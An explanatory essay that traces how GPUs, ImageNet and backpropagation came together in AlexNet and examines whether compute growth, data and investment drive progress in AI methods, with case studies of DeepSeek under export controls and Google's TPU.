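Nvidia developed GPUs for gamers. By the mid-2000s its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought that scientists could use the same chips for work such as simulating weather or looking for oil. Until then, programmers had to rewrite other calculations as drawing operations to run them on a GPU. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers write more ordinary code for its GPUs, and it released the first version in 2007. Chips designed for neural networks became common only after 2012.

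Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet in 2007, when she became a professor at Princeton. As a doctoral student she had built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. She had also read an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted pictures of all of them. Her team hardly thought about neural networks, and the paper that introduced the dataset, *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), begins with the rapid growth of images on the internet and the need for better ways to index and search them.

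### How large was AlexNet's margin?

The contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. A program could give five guesses for each test picture, and it made an error if none was right. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give the official results in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

| Year | Winning team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
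| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional network | 6.7% |

AlexNet beat the 2011 winner by 9.4 percentage points, four times the previous year's improvement. A version trained on additional ImageNet pictures reached an error rate of 15.3%. The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods seem to have stalled.

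The ImageNet organisers changed some of the categories each year, so comparisons between years are inexact. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also tested their method on the 2010 pictures, where its error was below 19%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner. The change of categories therefore explains little of the gain.

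### The case for chance

Few people thought ImageNet was a good idea. A few months into the project, a mentor told Li she had taken it "way too far", and colleagues doubted existing programs could benefit from so many pictures. When the dataset was ready, the main computer-vision conference gave it a poster instead of a talk.

A chance office assignment also shaped the dataset. Princeton gave Li a room next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Li took ImageNet's categories from WordNet. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, recounts that Li also found one senior ally, the computer scientist Kai Li, when few others backed the project. Without either of them, Fei-Fei Li might well still have built a large dataset, since she was already planning one,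 but it would probably have been different.

CUDA looked like a mistake for several years, and a more cautious company might have dropped it. Nvidia spent billions on a market that barely existed, and by the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

The support vector machines that won the first two contests are weaker evidence. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms, but according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, so those contests did not test the method that later won. They do show how little interest there was in trying it on the new dataset.

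The dates also fit chance reasonably well. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation date from 1989, CUDA from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009, a span of twenty years. In the earlier model of three unrelated lines, each with an average wait of ten years, the gap between first and last averages 15 years and exceeds 20 about a quarter of the time. CUDA and ImageNet came only two years apart, but in the model the last line arrives within two years of the second 18% of the time. The model's rates are illustrative, but no plausible rate makes these dates look like a rapid response to the method.

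The doubts people expressed only partly support the chance account. They are good evidence that nobody built GPUs or ImageNet for neural networks, but they don't show that programmable GPUs or large labelled datasets would never have existed without Huang or Li.

### The case for a common cause

Gamers paid for most of the progress in GPUs, because video games need the same calculation done for many pixels at once. Training a neural network involves similar repetition, so demand from gamers made computing cheaper for neural networks before their developers were a market worth serving.

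The pictures also came from outside AI. People had begun to post their photographs on sites such as Flickr, and search engines could find pictures for a given word. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources. Ten years earlier, nobody could have collected millions of varied photographs so cheaply.

The remaining obstacle was labelling. Li's group first hired undergraduates, but then worked out how long the job would take. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, show the calculation. They assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people to check every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

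$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600 \text{ million seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}.$$

This is the time one person would need without ever stopping, so the constraint was the supply of affordable labellers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, which had opened a couple of years earlier, solved the problem by letting the group hire as many people as it could pay. The work took about two years in all. According to History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers*, ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, three million in December and more than 11 million by April 2010.

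Other groups were using the same opportunities. According to slides from a Georgia Tech lecture, Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth bought 100,000 image labels on Mechanical Turk for $5,000, in work they presented in 2008. The Tiny Images collection, also from 2008, had about 80 million pictures, but each was only 32 pixels square and nobody had checked the labels. The LotusHill collection had more than 600,000 carefully annotated pictures and frames but was not free. None of these would have served AlexNet as well as ImageNet did. Still, several teams enlarged their image collections within a few years of one another, as one would expect if cheap pictures and cheap labelling were driving the work.

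### Did falling computing costs lie behind all of them?

Cheaper chips gave gamers better graphics, made larger neural networks affordable, and spread the cameras and websites that supplied ImageNet's pictures. The same trend therefore affected GPUs, neural networks and ImageNet.

Jeffrey Dean, who later led research at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once. He thought that using 64 processors instead of one would be enough to solve interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022), he writes that it actually took about a million times the computing power of 1990, which became available from about 2008. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) estimated that the computing power one euro buys had grown between 100-fold and 1,000-fold per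 decade. At those rates, a million-fold increase from 1990 would take 20 to 30 years, so neural networks would have become useful between 2010 and 2020.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Dean arrived at his figure after the networks had succeeded, and nobody in 1990 knew that a million-fold increase was needed. Even so, the calculation shows how a smooth trend can produce a cluster of advances. The price of computing fell for decades before neural networks became competitive on photographs, then reached a level at which several things became possible within a few years.

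Cheap computing doesn't explain everything. LeCun and others developed their methods when computers were slow, and the psychologist George Miller started WordNet in 1985 to study how the mind organises words. The trend towards cheaper computing makes the decade unsurprising, but it can't explain why ImageNet appeared in 2009 rather than 2006 or 2013. The exact year depended on decisions such as Li's and on accidents such as who had the next office.

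GPUs also come close to the price shock that would best distinguish induced innovation from chance, because progress in AI did not cause their early improvement. Work on training neural networks with GPUs increased afterwards. According to Dean, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly twenty times faster on a GPU in 2004, before CUDA existed. Two more groups had followed by 2006. By 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues had reported speed-ups of as much as 72.6 times for some learning algorithms. That year Hinton's group also used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. The response took about two years from CUDA's release, similar to the fastest responses to energy prices and cotton shortages. Backpropagation already existed, but cheap hardware led researchers to take it up again.

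### How close were other teams?

Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, had most of what AlexNet needed two years before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In a 2010 paper, the group used plain backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm", to train networks with up to 12 million weights on a single GPU. The best network misread 0.35% of handwritten digits in a standard test, a lower error rate than any published result. Training it took 114.5 hours. An ordinary processor, which was forty times slower at most of the work, would have needed about six months. The group had only 60,000 training digits, so they stretched and rotated them slightly before each pass to make new examples. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

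In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved to convolutional networks. Their *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) reported the best published results on handwritten digits and on two collections of object pictures. Two of the four graphics cards in their machine were GTX 580s, the model that the Toronto team used for AlexNet. That spring they went back to plain networks without convolutional layers, combined several of them and beat all earlier published results on digits (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

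They did not use ImageNet. Their hardest task was CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. ImageNet's contest had about 24 times as many pictures and a hundred times as many categories. They wrote in their January report that further programming could speed up the code if future tasks needed it, so a lack of computing power was probably not the only reason they didn't use ImageNet. Nobody in the group seems to have considered it the obvious next step.

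Other teams combined different pairs of the three inputs. In 2011 a team from Amsterdam and Trento trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won the ImageNet contest's new task of locating objects in pictures. Google researchers built a system called DistBelief, which spread the training of one neural network over many ordinary computers, and used it to train a network a hundred times larger than earlier ones on still frames from YouTube videos. They then adapted this network to ImageNet's full range of more than 20,000 categories, where it beat earlier methods, and published the result a few months before AlexNet's win.

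| Work | Neural network | GPU | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hinton's group, speech, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010–2011 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amsterdam and Trento, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google, 2012 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers had therefore combined each pair of inputs before or during the year Toronto combined all three. We would expect this sort of pattern if cheap inputs attract people who look for uses for them, and it is hard to explain if only one group could have found the combination.

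The Toronto team's steps also look like responses to the available data and hardware. After the speech results in 2009, Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, and he asked the company for a free one, which it refused. Krizhevsky had put CIFAR10 together that year, so he knew how much a network could gain from labelled pictures. At least one sceptical vision researcher had told Hinton that the field would notice only results on the real-world datasets it used. Li had set up the ImageNet contest to attract people to a dataset they were ignoring. Backpropagation, CUDA and ImageNet had largely separate origins, but people who saw what each offered combined them on purpose.

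### How long would the result have been delayed without AlexNet?

One way to estimate the delay is to extend the earlier trend in error rates, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does this in three ways. If the error had kept falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. It was four years ahead if the error had fallen by the same proportion each year, and six if the reciprocal of the error had risen by the same amount each year. On these assumptions, the older methods would have reached 16.4% error in about 2015, 2016 or 2018.

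These figures rest on only two earlier contests, as AI Impacts points out, and small changes shift them a lot. The best error rate without a neural network fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year. At that pace, matching AlexNet would have taken nearly ten more years.

Another problem with the trend is that it estimates how long support vector machines would have needed, when what matters is how soon another team would have trained a large neural network on ImageNet. That depends on the number of teams and how likely each was to try. Suppose that three teams could have done it and that each had a 30% chance of doing so in any year. The probability that at least one succeeded would then be 66% within a year and 88% within two. If each had only a 10% chance a year, those probabilities would fall to 27% and 47%.

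The evidence is mixed. Cireşan's group had fast code for convolutional networks from January 2011 but did not enter the ImageNet contest in 2011 or 2012, which favours the lower figure. AlexNet was the only deep network in the 2012 contest. On the other hand, Google's team was already testing neural networks on ImageNet, and Hinton's speech results had shown what GPUs could do. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Many groups evidently had enough skill and could get the chips and images, but most had lacked a reason to think that combining them would work well.

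A delay of one to three years therefore seems most likely, but nobody has measured it, and the estimate depends on a judgement about what a few teams would have tried next. The 2013 entries can't settle the question, because those teams had seen AlexNet and many had copied its methods. For the delay to be longer, every neural network team would have had to overlook the field's largest labelled image collection for several more years.

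### Is 2012 typical?

In a 2016 Edge essay, Alexander Wissner-Gross listed six AI advances that came much sooner after their datasets than after their algorithms. The lags between algorithm and advance are 10, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 23 years, an average of 18.2. The lags between dataset and advance are 3, 6, 0, 1, 4 and 2 years, an average of 2.7. These match the averages he gives, about eighteen and less than three. His computer vision example is GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2014. Replacing it with AlexNet makes the averages 17.8 and 2.3, so 2012 fits his pattern.

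The 2012 case fits less well with Wissner-Gross's suggestion that data held these advances back, because the chips were as new as the images. Cireşan's report of January 2011 described the GTX 580's series as part of Nvidia's latest generation, and switching from an older card to one of these new designs had made the group's program two to three times faster. If Wissner-Gross's list included hardware, its lag would be about two years, the same as for the contest's data. He also dates each method by its oldest part. AlexNet's convolutional design was 23 years old, but dropout was new, and dating the network by dropout would bring the method's lag close to zero.

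Data was probably not the only thing holding back chess programs, either. He counts a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as Deep Blue's key dataset, but if a modern program can match Deep Blue on a 1994 desktop computer, better methods could have produced the same strength earlier.

In 2025 Jack Morris made a similar argument about language models in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He names four advances and credits each to a new source of data.

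- AlexNet made use of ImageNet.
- The Transformer made it possible to learn from most of the text on the web.
- Training on human feedback, which he dates to 2022, used people's judgements of which answers were better.
- Reasoning models, from 2024, learned from programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

He adds that the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that another architecture might have handled ImageNet if nobody had invented AlexNet.

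Most of Morris's data sources were not new when people began training on them. The web had held enormous amounts of text for years before the Transformer appeared in 2017, and compilers are older than backpropagation. Morris describes each advance as the first time anyone used the source at scale. Something else must have arrived last, whether a method, enough compute or the idea of trying. Human ratings are different because developers collected them specifically to train their models, so in that case the method led to the data. Of his four examples, only ImageNet clearly has the order that Wissner-Gross described, in which an old method is applied to a new dataset within a few years.

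Morris's best evidence that methods matter little comes from researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, a state-space model, in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. This suggests that several methods can get similar results from one dataset. It doesn't show that the alternative would have come as early, since those researchers already had the Transformer's score to aim for. The comparison also leaves out the cost of compute. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the older LSTM needed many times the compute of a Transformer, which at 2017 prices could have meant a wait of several years.

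Both lists leave out the combinations that failed, so they can show how old the inputs to a breakthrough usually are, but not how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough.

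## Does more compute bring forth new AI methods?

Neither list includes hardware. Yet some AI researchers have long held that hardware determines the pace of progress, and that suitable methods appear once machines are fast enough.

### Moravec, Sutton and Hooker

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He came to this view in the early 1970s, while programming a mainframe to judge depth from pairs of pictures. As he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the machine was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

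In a chapter of his 1998 book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec also predicted when cheap machines would match the brain's computing power. He compared the retina with vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that it does the equivalent of a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. The units differ and the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, but his date was about right.

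An obvious objection to Moravec's argument is that chips had improved for decades while AI disappointed. According to a blog summary, *humans prepare to meet your strange* (2003), he replied that AI funding had fallen so far that researchers' computing power stayed almost constant until the 1990s. If so, the slow decades fit his claim, but they would fit just as well if a shortage of money had held back AI directly.

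*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use more compute win in the long run. Compute seems fixed over the few years of a research project, so researchers try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. Over a longer period, compute becomes vastly cheaper, and the general methods overtake the hand-crafted ones. Sutton's example is chess, where he recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. That search relied on a lot of compute, but Stockfish's strength on old hardware suggests that better methods could have replaced most of it.

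Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* is more pessimistic. An idea wins the lottery when it suits the hardware and software that people already have, whether or not it is the best idea. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, and few researchers can pursue a method that runs slowly on the chips everyone uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chip designers optimise for Transformers, so alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, may get less attention than they deserve.

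More compute could bring forth methods in three ways. It lets researchers test more ideas by running more experiments. It reveals advantages that don't show up in small tests. It also favours existing ideas that suit the available chips. This third effect changes which ideas people use without adding new ones, so a field can look inventive when it is mostly adopting its own older ideas.

### What 36 methods cost to develop

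If compute matters because it is needed for experiments, developing new methods should require a lot of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. All were innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For each, he added up the arithmetic operations used in the original paper's experiments.

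| Operations used | Number | Methods and year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Warp specialization (2014), SentencePiece (2018), ZeRO (2019), ZeRO-Offload (2021), PTD-P (2021), sequence parallelism (2022), breadth-first pipelines (2022), fully sharded training (2023), zero-bubble pipelines (2023) |
| Below 10²⁰ | 5 | Byte-pair encoding (2015), Transformer (2017), AdamW (2017), memory-saving attention (2021), rotary position embedding (2021) |
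| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 | RMSNorm (2019), SwiGLU (2020), FlashAttention (2022), context parallelism (2023) |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | GPipe (2018), removal of duplicate lines (2019), 8-bit number formats (2022), LLM.int8() (2022), grouped-query attention (2023), auxiliary-loss-free load balancing (2024) |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | Tensor parallelism (2019), fill-in-the-middle (2022), position encoding for longer texts (2023), DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle (2024), Llama 3 scaling laws (2024) |
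| Above 10²³ | 7 | Chinchilla scaling laws (2022), FP8-LM (2023), DeepSeekMoE (2024), multi-head latent attention (2024), multi-token prediction (2024), DeepSeek's version of it (2024), finishing on high-quality data (2024) |

The amount of compute used to develop these methods varies widely. At its rated speed, one H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours, but would need 12 years for those in the first paper on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several words ahead. Most of the nine methods with negligible totals do the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors only had to run a few steps to check that they worked. Some of the nine still needed hundreds of chips at once.

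Among the other 27, the operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of researchers' hardware grew 2.14-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more money as well as getting more computing for each dollar.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half, as would a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically.

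That average covers a period of sharp change. In his table, 15 of the 22 methods published before 2023 used fewer than 10²¹ operations, but only 3 of the 14 published from 2023 on did. The result for hardware is less certain, because 13 of the 36 papers lack enough detail for a hardware estimate, including six of the seven that used the most operations.

A team may also have used more compute than it needed. Researchers with more chips run larger tests, partly because they can, and might have reached the same conclusion with less. On the other hand, the totals understate compute use because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep private. The catalogue therefore shows that recent methods came from people with a lot of compute, but it is only weak evidence that the methods required it.

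### Can chips stand in for researchers?

A laboratory with ten times the chips and the same staff will find many more methods only if compute can do some of the researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ from how far firms shifted from people to chips as chips became relatively cheaper.

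Their first specification measures research compute in plain operations and gives σ = 2.58, so chips and researchers can easily replace each other. Their second measures it by how many experiments a firm could run at the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that chips and researchers can't replace each other at all.

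The same history can support both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of chip time falls to a tenth of its earlier level, wages stay the same, a firm's research compute and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows fourfold.

| | Counting operations | Counting experiments at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to a researcher | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
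| Amount per researcher | Rises 250-fold | Falls to a quarter |
| Implied σ | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Each operation became cheaper, but a full-size experiment became more expensive because it now contains 1,000 times as many operations. The first count is therefore the right one if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The data can't answer this question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second regression and cancels out, so the regression measures only how a firm's headcount moved with relative prices, not how the firm used chips for research. The assumed ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development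 compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

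A longer record suggests that people matter a great deal. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that available computing power doubled about every two years while the number of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain the difference with a standard production function,

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8},$$

where Y is research output, K is compute, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. Ten years of growth multiplies K by 32, and 32 to the power 0.2 is exactly 2.

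The weight of 0.2 comes from the share of income that American research organisations do not spend on staff. AI laboratories spend a much larger share of their money on chips, so the weight may be too low for them. Scores on AI benchmarks also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers did. The formula assumes that σ is 1, so it can't help settle the dispute about σ, but it does show that a 32-fold increase in compute can go with a modest increase in the number of new ideas.

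### Advantages that appear only at scale

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this reduction by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the effect. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold reduction. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their parts for each word, brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold reduction unexplained.

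They think it is missing because small models can't show it. Their earlier comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and a simple calculation shows how fast such an advantage can grow. Suppose the error of the old method falls in proportion to C^(−a) as compute C grows, and that of the new one in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The factor by which the new method saves compute is then proportional to

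$$C^{\,b/a-1}.$$

If b is a quarter larger than a, the saving increases tenfold each time compute increases 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributed another 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, progress over the same period may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues expect from ten years of better chips.

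The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text shows how scale can reveal a method. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. Two years later, the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the error partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments. The two rules perform about equally well at the sizes OpenAI tested, so the mistake mattered much only at larger ones. The DeepMind team used about 10²³ operations to find it, while half the methods in Barnett's catalogue required no more than a hundredth of that.

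Ho and colleagues had looked for gains that depend on scale and found them negligible. Statistical models in which better methods change the rate at which performance improves with compute fitted their data hardly better than models with no progress in methods. But they studied published systems, which used more compute over time, so a gain that depends on scale can easily look like one that comes with time. Gundlach and colleagues varied compute separately, but only in very small models, and their figure for 2023 extrapolates far beyond what they tested. Their controlled experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the size of the gain in 2023 is much less certain.

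Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for why methods seem to need scale. One is that good methods simply work that way. In an extreme version, with A for the quality of methods and T for training compute,

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T.$$

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and a better method adds nothing until there is more compute. The other explanation is induced innovation. Laboratories expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would use it and had little reason to look for ones that work best on a fixed budget. If this explanation is right, a long shortage of chips would lead people to find different methods.

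### Do methods and compute share a cause?

Money could explain why methods have improved as compute has grown, without either causing the other. Investors pay for both chips and salaries, so a boom produces larger models and more researchers with ideas at the same time. The growth rates fit this explanation well. Cunningham and colleagues report recent annual growth of two- to threefold in the number of staff at leading AI companies, 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips and about threefold in the efficiency of training methods. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, as Barnett reports, extra spending accounts for the remaining 2.5-fold growth in chips.

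One way to test the objection is to look at periods when funding fell. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s don't stand out in their comparison of inputs and outputs. This would count against money as the common cause, but before 2000 they had only one figure per decade, too few to show a fall that lasted a few years.

Controlled experiments are better evidence. Gundlach and colleagues trained the same two networks with different amounts of compute, so new investors or recruits could not have caused the Transformer's growing advantage. Money therefore can't explain why compute makes some methods more valuable, though it can explain why so many people were looking for methods and how quickly they found them.

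To separate the two influences properly, a company would have to give some teams more chips and others more people, then compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial but note that it would be expensive. Without one, the closest substitute is a change in chip supply that the researchers did not choose.

### Scarcity: the export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and a year later the United States restricted that too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on H800s. Many people took the model's low cost as proof that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to invent new methods.

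Barnett's catalogue contains 17 of the methods in DeepSeek-V3, nine of which are older than the controls. The table shows the ones that most clearly save chips, memory or traffic between chips.

| Method | Published | Origin | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | United States | Time, by letting a chip calculate while it exchanges data |
| ZeRO | 2019 | United States | Memory, by dividing training information among chips |
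| 8-bit numbers (three papers) | 2022–2023 | Britain and United States | Memory and traffic |
| Zero-bubble pipelines | November 2023 | Singapore | Time that chips spend waiting for one another |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | DeepSeek | Calculation per word |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | Memory while the model writes |

The export controls affected the H800 most directly by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek dealt with this largely by adapting methods from elsewhere. British cotton spinners did much the same when they revived an American gin during the Civil War. Companies with unrestricted access to chips developed the 8-bit methods, so companies can want to save compute even without a ban.

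DeepSeek's own contributions give better support to the idea that scarcity steers invention. All five in the catalogue date from 2024, and the two in the table greatly reduce what a model needs to run. But DeepSeekMoE refines mixture-of-experts networks, which go back to the early 1990s. Saving memory while a model generates text also lowers the cost of serving customers, which every AI company wants. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it has no earlier record from which to judge whether it would have worked on something else without the controls.

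DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but evidently enough to run some of the largest published experiments on new methods. Its multi-head latent attention, mixture-of-experts design and version of multi-token prediction are among the seven methods in the catalogue that used more than 10²³ operations. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the controls.

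Later studies disagree about how the controls affect progress in methods. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in rival countries, because the chips already there are enough for most experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may slow progress in methods substantially. Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish discovering a method from benefiting from it. A Chinese laboratory may be able to invent or copy most methods with the chips it has, but benefit less from those whose advantage grows with scale. Barnett adds that strong limits could push researchers towards methods that suit small systems, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a long shortage to do the same. Neither has measured such a shift. Doing so would require comparing Chinese laboratories with similar ones that the controls did not affect.

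### Which methods follow compute?

Methods for dividing one training run among many chips follow the growth of compute most closely. Tensor parallelism, ZeRO and most of the others in Barnett's catalogue appeared between 2018 and 2023, as companies assembled clusters of hundreds and then thousands of chips. Developers tested three of them on hardware equivalent to between 350 and 480 H100s. Nobody without such a cluster would have had much reason to look for these methods, or been able to check that they worked. Rules for allocating a large compute budget, such as Chinchilla's, belong in the same group, because the errors they correct waste little compute at small scale.

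Many refinements do not depend on large amounts of compute. RMSNorm, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and SwiGLU, which changes the function each unit computes, each needed fewer than 10²¹ operations. Such changes help small models about as much as large ones, so researchers could have found them on modest machines. Their timing probably depends more on how many people were looking for them than on the compute available.

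The Transformer falls between these groups. Its inventors used a single machine with eight GPUs, so the invention did not depend on a large amount of compute. But they designed it to process all the words of a text in parallel, which GPUs do well, and listed faster training among its advantages. Cheap parallel hardware influenced what they were looking for, and later growth in compute made the Transformer far more valuable than their own experiments could show.

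Growth in compute contributed even less to the invention of backpropagation and the LSTM, which both predate programmable GPUs. It determined only when they succeeded. This suggests that growth in compute is a fairly good guide to when a known method will start to outperform others and what engineers will work on next, but a poor one to when somebody will think of a new kind of method.

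## Do successful AI methods call forth new chips and datasets?

Once a method works well enough for people to want it in products, someone has a reason to build chips and collect data for it. AlexNet ran on chips made for video games. Within a few years of its ImageNet win, several companies were designing chips for neural networks, and Google has described in unusual detail how its own came about.

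### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's engineers began discussing special chips for their data centres in 2006 but dropped the idea because the few applications that could have used them could run almost for free on the company's spare computers. Then neural networks cut word errors in speech recognition by 30%, the biggest gain in twenty years. In 2013 Google forecast that its data centres would have to double if people spoke to its voice search for three minutes a day.

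Google started a high-priority project to build a chip for running trained networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with a target of ten times better value than GPUs. It kept buying GPUs to train the networks. The slides of a 2017 talk by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, date the start of the project to 2014 and put the chip in use 15 months later.

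The response lag was therefore about two years from the forecast, and longer from the method's first success. Norman Jouppi, the chip's senior architect, wrote in a blog post quoted by AIwire (2017) that the need had emerged about six years earlier, as deep learning spread through Google's products. Counted from 2011, the lag was four years.

The TPU is a clear case of one input prompting another, because its builders named the method that led them to make it, and that method came first. It also fits Rosenberg's account of focusing devices, since Google was responding to a bottleneck it foresaw. In their haste, the engineers left out circuits that skip multiplications by zero and used slow memory, which held back four of the six applications they tested. They estimated that the faster memory of a GPU from the same period would have roughly tripled the chip's speed. Even so, the TPU ran neural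 networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the other processors in Google's data centres.

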